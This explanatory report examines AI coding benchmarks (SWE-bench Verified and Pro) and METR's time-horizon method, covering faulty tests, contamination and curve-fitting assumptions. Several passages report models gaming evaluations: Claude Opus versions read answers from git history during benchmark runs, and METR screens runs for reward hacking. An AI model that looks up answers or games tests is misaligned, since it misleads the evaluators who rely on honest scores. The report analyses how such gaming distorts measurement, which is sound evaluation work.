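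Cursor then deleted the git history and blocked the internet, except for sites that supply software packages. That cut Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model had the largest drop in the study, losing 20.7 points to end at 54.0%, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

If Opus 4.8 looked up the answer in 63% of its successes, those successes made up about 55% of all tasks, yet closing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the answers, so counting lookups exaggerates their effect on scores. Rerunning the agent in a closed environment is a better measure, although it also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately read.

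According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the data company Datacurve also saw Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix from the git history in over 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most models did not. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, describes similar runs in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It now hides the history and blocks GitHub, but warns that stronger models may find other workarounds. Epoch AI also removes the later history and blocks network access in its SWE-bench runs.

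Jain notes that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future changes from their test environments and made further repairs in early 2026, but that Cursor had been using older copies. Scores from before and after these repairs are not directly comparable.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests usually make agents look worse than they are. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks:

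- In 35.5%, the tests demand a detail of the code that the issue never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for additional features that the issue never asks for.
- In 5.1%, there are other faults.

In one task, the agent must make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read the type hints in the code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails because the tests cannot start. In a SymPy task, the original fix corrected three bugs in one function. The agent receives a report of only one, but the tests check all three.

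A 59.4% share of 138 tasks is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. An agent that did exactly what each issue asked, solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would solve 418 tasks and score 83.6%.

By September 2026, seven models had scored 95% or more on Vals AI's SWE-bench leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

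A model can use what it knows of a project's later history to meet requirements that a task doesn't spell out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called edit_only, which the issue does not spell out. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it used this knowledge to guess what the hidden tests would check.

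The agent may also have looked up the answer. Vals AI runs its agents in isolated environments, but in describing its method it does not mention removing the git history or blocking internet access. A skilled agent can also sometimes guess what the tests require. The pyreverse tests import get_annotation together with get_visibility, so an agent that followed the project's naming convention for functions might have chosen the right name without looking it up.

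The 84% limit is not a hard one, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and some of them may be difficult but possible. A model that scores 97% has passed many tests that required more than the issue said, but we cannot tell from the score alone whether it cheated or passed them some other way.

The 59.4% also applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, where the faults are probably different, because o3 would have failed tests that reject most correct solutions but not tests that accept bad ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate for all of Verified at 5–10%, well below the 16.4% that OpenAI's audit implies. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench page.

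### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. It had found some leaked answers in the benchmark, but no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter compared the instructions, tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1% of the total) broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so more may be broken.

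Faults in Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. Overly strict tests and misleading or incomplete instructions can make a correct solution fail, but other tests check so little that an unfinished solution passes. The engineers chose these weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. In both reviews, roughly another quarter of the tasks have faults that could make a correct solution fail. An agent that failed all of that quarter and passed the rest would score about 76%.

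The best score on Deng and colleagues' benchmark was 80.3% at the time of the audit. Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 89.9%, according to a collection of mostly company-reported results. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in Cursor's closed environment, just under the estimated limit.

OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks. The Decoder points out that calling a test contaminated can cast doubt on high scores from rivals, especially makers of open models. But the examples in the February audit come from public tasks, so anyone can check that the pyreverse tests require a function the issue does not name. OpenAI also published evidence against GPT-5.2 and withdrew its advice within five months. Its estimates of how many tasks are broken depend much more on judgment, as the difference between 200 and 249 shows. An independent audit would make them more convincing.

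SWE-bench's maintainers have closed the loophole that let models find answers in git history, but the SWE-bench site still describes the Verified issues as clear, the tests as correct and the tasks as solvable. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, now marks the top three results on its public leaderboard as runs in a harness whose maintainers fixed a git-history loophole in March 2026.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because models were copying fixes. It replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems that, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, come from private code and passed human expert review. Artificial Analysis' current *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists neither Pro nor DeepSWE among its nine tests.

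### What happens near the maximum

Equal gains in ability add fewer points as a score nears 100%. If ability is measured in log-odds, a gain that raises one agent's score from 50% to 73% would raise another's from 90% to 96%, and a third's from 97% to just under 99%.

Faulty tests bring the flattening forward. If f is the share of faulty tasks, p is the success rate on sound tasks and g is the success rate on faulty ones, the score is:

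(1 − f) × p + f × g

Faulty tasks can make a benchmark's scores understate or overstate progress. Suppose the share of faulty tasks, f, is 16.4%, as in the audit of Verified. An agent that fails all the faulty tasks and improves from 90% to 95% on the sound ones has halved its failures on the sound tasks, but its overall score rises only from 75% to 79%. Another agent could stay at 95% on the sound tasks and learn to pass 80% of the faulty ones. If it did so by remembering the fixes, its score would rise from 79% to 93% with no improvement in its programming.

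Both may have happened on Verified. The best score rose by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's February audit, and then reached 97.0% by September.

Verified now does little to distinguish the leading models. Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 2.0 points, or ten tasks, which is within the margin of error of about 2.4 points for a difference between two such scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same two models are 9.4 points apart. Opus 5 scores 8.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Verified and 30.3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

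Longer tasks have also stopped being harder. GPT-5.2 solved 89% of the Verified tasks that would take an engineer under 15 minutes and 38% of those that would take one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 97% of the shorter tasks and 98% of the longer ones. Its few failures seem to have little to do with task length, and faulty tests or chance may explain many of them. Vals AI has archived its SWE-bench leaderboard and no longer runs new models on it.

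### How much of the gain survives

Private code is the best check over a longer period, because an agent cannot find it on the web and a model is much less likely to have trained on it. In the September 2025 paper that introduced SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 15.7% on the benchmark's private start-up code. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's private leaderboard for the benchmark with 51.5%. This gain of about 36 points is larger than the gain of about 20 points on the public tasks, where the comparable scores are 41.8% for GPT-5 and 61.5% for Muse Spark.

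Some of the increase may come from a better harness, and a project's git history can contain the fix even if the project is private. The choice of 276 tasks adds about six points of uncertainty to each score. None of this seems large enough to account for the full 36-point gain.

Over shorter periods, the results are mixed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points at the highest effort setting. In the closed environment Jain used, the lead was 6.0 points, so about 40% of the apparent improvement remained. For an earlier pair, the lead was larger on fresh tasks. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 1.8 points on Verified and by 7.9 points on the January tasks in SWE-rebench, although 7.9 points is only about four tasks.

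Most of the improvement in coding agents since 2025 therefore looks real. The size of any single gain is much less certain, and a lead of a few points on Verified or the public part of Pro is weak evidence that one model is better at programming than another.

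## How does the time-horizon method turn task results into a trend?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compare models from different years using tasks measured by human working time. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculate each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

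Kwa and colleagues did this work at METR, which has a staff of about 30. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies. The major AI companies give it computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models.

### Timing people on the tasks

METR's first suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), has 170 tasks from three collections:

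- SWAA has 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these for models from before 2023, which could do little else.
- HCAST has 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, which all count as eight hours.

In a three-second task, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, because the programmer has to infer the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the goal is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold by writing code for graphics chips.

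METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asked them to work as fast as they could. Their attempts, over 800 in all, took 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that METR paid extra for speed or success, and that attempts failed when people gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours.

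A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a method that works with logarithms because its logarithm is the average of the logarithms of the times. For 21 HCAST tasks in the first suite, Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates instead of measured times.

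### Running the models

METR describes its evaluation process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements. The team first tries the new model on a small development set, picks a suitable harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts six independent runs of every task in a separate test set (the 2025 paper used eight). Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like reward hacking, and several people review these and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

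Each run then has to count as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a score instead, so Kwa and colleagues set a passing mark at human level. On HCAST, this mark is the target score that the human professionals also tried to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The method also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

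### From successes to a curve

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the first suite, the logarithm of human time explains 83% of the variation in average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also finds that, overall, human time is a good guide to how difficult a task is for AI, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

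For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

success probability = logistic(b × (log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithm is base 2, b is the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the model's results.

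For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, both on the first suite. These two horizons determine the curve. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405.

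A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Multiplying by b gives log-odds of 0.92, which is a success rate of 71%. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon, which gives 43%. The same calculation works for any length:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
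| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. The other rows show that Opus 4.5's success rate declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff at 4 hours and 49 minutes. It fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and still completes some that take a full day.

Opus 4.5's curve was also flatter than usual. Its 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter for the models in the 2025 paper. The model set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Someone who needed dependable results on half-hour tasks would have noticed little improvement. The suite had few long tasks, though, so part of this difference may be noise.

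Employers would often like to know the 99% horizon, which the formula puts at under seven seconds for Opus 4.5. METR doesn't publish such figures. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. The fit is also weak in that range, because success rates jump between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the longer HCAST tasks.

### How uncertain one model's horizon is

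METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on resampled data. It draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks in those families and the runs of each task. It fits a new curve to each sample and records the new horizon. The spread of the results over 10,000 rounds gives a confidence interval.

For Opus 4.5 on the first suite, the interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). The upper end is so high because the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee explains that the method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would drop to half.

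The trend across models is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If the one-hour tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than the individual points. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports their view. Its doubling times change by less than 10%, while the horizons change more.

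### From horizons to a doubling time

The final step is to plot each frontier model's horizon against its release date, with horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line:

log2 h = a + r × date

On this scale, each unit up is a doubling. If r is the number of doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/r days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons are much shorter but double at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

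The endpoints give a rough check on the fitted trend. The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3 in a little over six years. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, which works out to one doubling every 193 days. This is a bit faster than the fitted trend because o3 was above the line, and the paper takes this as a possible sign that progress sped up in 2024.

Some of the growth came from better recovery after mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Repeatedly trying an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of the GPT-4 failures but only two of the o1 failures. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16, but the tasks o1 failed were harder.

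### How a new suite changed the trend

In January 2026, METR released a revised suite, TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the definition or the human time of 53 others. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scorers, or were easy to reward-hack. The new suite has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take eight hours or more, up from 14.

With more long tasks, the intervals narrowed. The upper end for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. The other 26 rely on people's estimates, so the top of the scale depends heavily on how accurate those estimates are.

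| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Suite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | | TH1 | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
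| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1 | Lee |

You can calculate a doubling time from any two rows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes and Opus 4.5's is 320, which is 5.3 times as long. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. But two models are a poor basis for a trend. The doubling time would be 182 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon were at the low end of its interval, and 76 days if it were at the high end.

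The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged, partly because METR could not rerun the earliest models and kept their old results. But it made progress since 2023 look faster, because it lowered the horizons of older models from that period and raised those of newer ones. For example, the original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

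The models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It had also switched to different test software, but that accounts for a relatively small part of the difference. On the same TH1 tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new.

The starting year matters even more than the choice of suite. The last two columns of this table convert each TH1.1 doubling time into growth per year and the date when the horizon, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, would reach a working month of 167 hours.

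| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

A doubling time is hard to interpret without the starting year of the trend. The fit since 2024 may be the best guide to current progress, but it uses the fewest models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven models. In 2025, they projected that the long-run trend would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029. They warned that most of the uncertainty came from two questions their calculation did not cover, whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

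### The end of the scale

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the TH1.1 suite nearly saturated and said that stronger models would require longer tasks. Opus 4.6's interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values, so its January figures are not exactly comparable with later ones.

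On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which fits its own lines to METR's data, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, so its lines for the strongest models are projected from weaker ones. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it stays within the suite's range for longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview at about four hours on METR's 80% chart.

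METR's tracker never covered all the best models. After the May update, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 introduced TH2, the successor to TH1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities have continued to grow exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that require judgment than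 on coding.

Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart. This is close to METR's figure of 131 days for models since 2023 on TH1.1, and much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper. Kinniment and colleagues also use an index called MCI, and their appendices cover its modelling separately from the time-horizon checks.

Others have tried to extend the series indirectly. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He based this on Anthropic's internal capability index, not on results from METR's tasks. Such estimates assume that the past relationship between an index and the time horizon still holds. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. He argues,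 however, that figures like these greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research.

### What a horizon does not mean

In a 12-hour horizon, the 12 hours are how long a task takes a person, which is used to describe how hard the task is. People often misread the figure as how long an agent can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go. An agent can also run for days without achieving anything, which would not raise its horizon.

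A large amount of work also doesn't necessarily make a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the programmer has to remember what has already failed.

An agent can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were which could rely on the agent for some of them, but the horizon doesn't show which ones.

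The figure also applies only to the kinds of work in the suite, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI models cannot do some spatial puzzles that people find easy, but quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

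An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's eight-hour working day, because the people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or someone in their first week. Employees who know a project can be much faster. On a small set of real changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a maintainer could do a contractor's two-hour task in 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

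METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, as benchmark tasks usually are. Few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived for such reasons. Even an employer whose work closely resembled METR's tasks should expect an agent with an eight-hour horizon to fail about half of the eight-hour tasks it is given.

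## How much does the time-horizon trend depend on its assumptions?

An error changes the doubling time only if it affects newer models more than older ones, and over a long trend even a large error may change it little. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 50% horizon doubled 7.7 times, or once every 138 days. The doubling time would be 159 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours, and 122 days if it were 24 hours.

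### Which tasks are in the suite

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days in TH1 to 131 days in TH1.1, even though METR kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, some in revised form. The new doubling time is barely inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, and METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. Such a large shift from a partial change suggests that the doubling time is quite sensitive to the mix of tasks. Some of the shift may come from the choice of models, because METR retested only 14 of the original 33.

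The suite is small because the team chose to make the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, one of the 2025 paper's authors says in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen many of the answers. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the first suite to METR's contamination labels. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks.

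METR (2026) tested for this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* by recalculating the horizons without public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. METR counts only 34 of TH1.1's 228 tasks as public, a smaller share than Witkin does, so its private set may include some that he would consider exposed.

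Witkin would also give more prominence to the "messier" tasks, which resemble real work in that, for example, they give no clear feedback or make the agent look for information. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the first suite, which is a good reason to expect shorter horizons on real work. The doubling time would change only if agents improved at a different pace on messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found similar, though noisier, trends in various subsets of their tasks.

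### How long a task takes a person

Witkin's main complaint is about the people METR timed. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mostly through METR employees' professional contacts, and the first suite had times from about three successful attempts per task. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more for the same task.

METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, which had the opposite effect. If the whole group was unusually slow or fast, every horizon would be too long or too short by the same factor. The group's make-up is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a specific horizon, such as "12 hours", than to doubt the doubling time.

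Random errors in the human times distort the trend more, because they don't cancel out at the top of the scale. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If you sort tasks by such noisy figures, the longest times will tend to be overestimates. METR timed people on only five of TH1.1's 31 longest tasks, so most of the times at the top are researchers' estimates, which are noisier.

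To judge the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes using private tasks only. METR has little confidence in the exact correction and cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

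ErnestScribbler, in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the doubling times, which moved by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
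- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%.

The last adjustment shifts the horizons in the opposite direction from METR's noise correction, because counting only successful attempts leaves out the people who struggled most. METR has not yet made this adjustment, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

The reanalysis is only days old, and AI wrote nearly all of its code. ErnestScribbler also points out a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

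### Does human time measure difficulty?

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025), in *The latest AI scaling graph*, object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, but a simple program does it instantly, and early GPT models failed on passages of a dozen words. They argue that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. Its four-minute horizon would then result from which tasks METR happened to choose.

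METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that the time a task takes humans works in practice as a measure of difficulty, because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The method needs this relationship to hold only on average, so a few exceptions like word counting don't refute it.

The Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested how well it holds at each length in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used item-response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer:

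log-odds of success = a − b × f(log2 t)

Here a is a model's ability, t is the time a task takes a human, b is a constant shared by all the models, and f is the spline that converts t into difficulty. The fuller version also allows a task, or a whole family of tasks, to be harder or easier than expected from its length.

Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need up to about two minutes, hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, then rises again. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

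To check that the spline was not just following noise, they fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. The spline predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the advantage came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance.

Marcus and Davis therefore seem to be right about GPT-4. Its horizon lies in the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon by several minutes. But they are wrong about the scale as a whole, because human time predicts difficulty well over the rest of the range. For the strongest models, the spline and METR's curve nearly coincide.

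Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled each model's ability to fit METR's chart, the points matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so METR's line may track ability better than it tracks time. They also warn that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks.

### The curve between success and task length

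METR's March 2026 correction shows how a small change to the fitted curve can move the horizons. The fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks. If its curve is too flat, it falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. For the weakest models, a curve that is too flat understates the horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

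Cutting a time horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. This lengthens the doubling time by around 4% if it is measured over the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4, and by more than 10% if it is measured over only two or three.

Failures on very easy tasks also distort the curve. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on tasks of a few seconds, so failing one flattens the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

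Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also tested the curves on task families it had left out of the fit. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions, but several other curves did about as well.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is:

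success rate = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. The table takes METR's results for o3 and GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder, and those for Opus 4.6 from METR's March analysis.

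| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | 231 minutes |

The first three rows predate the March correction, and the penalty generally made 80% horizons too short. Noise in the human times also shortens them. After METR's noise adjustment, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a sixth of its 50% horizon instead of a tenth, still well below Ord's figure of a third.

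Much of the remaining gap could arise because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. For example, an agent might have a one-hour horizon on half of its tasks and a 16-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Over all its tasks, its 50% horizon would be about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. So Ord's model could be correct for each kind of task and still fail for the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian found signs of such a mixture in METR's data: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run were independent.

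The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs reliable results. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives 19 seconds. For 48-hour tasks, Ord's model predicts 6% success and METR's curve predicts 30%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two curve shapes on mathematical programming puzzles. Both rank the AI models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar magnitude.

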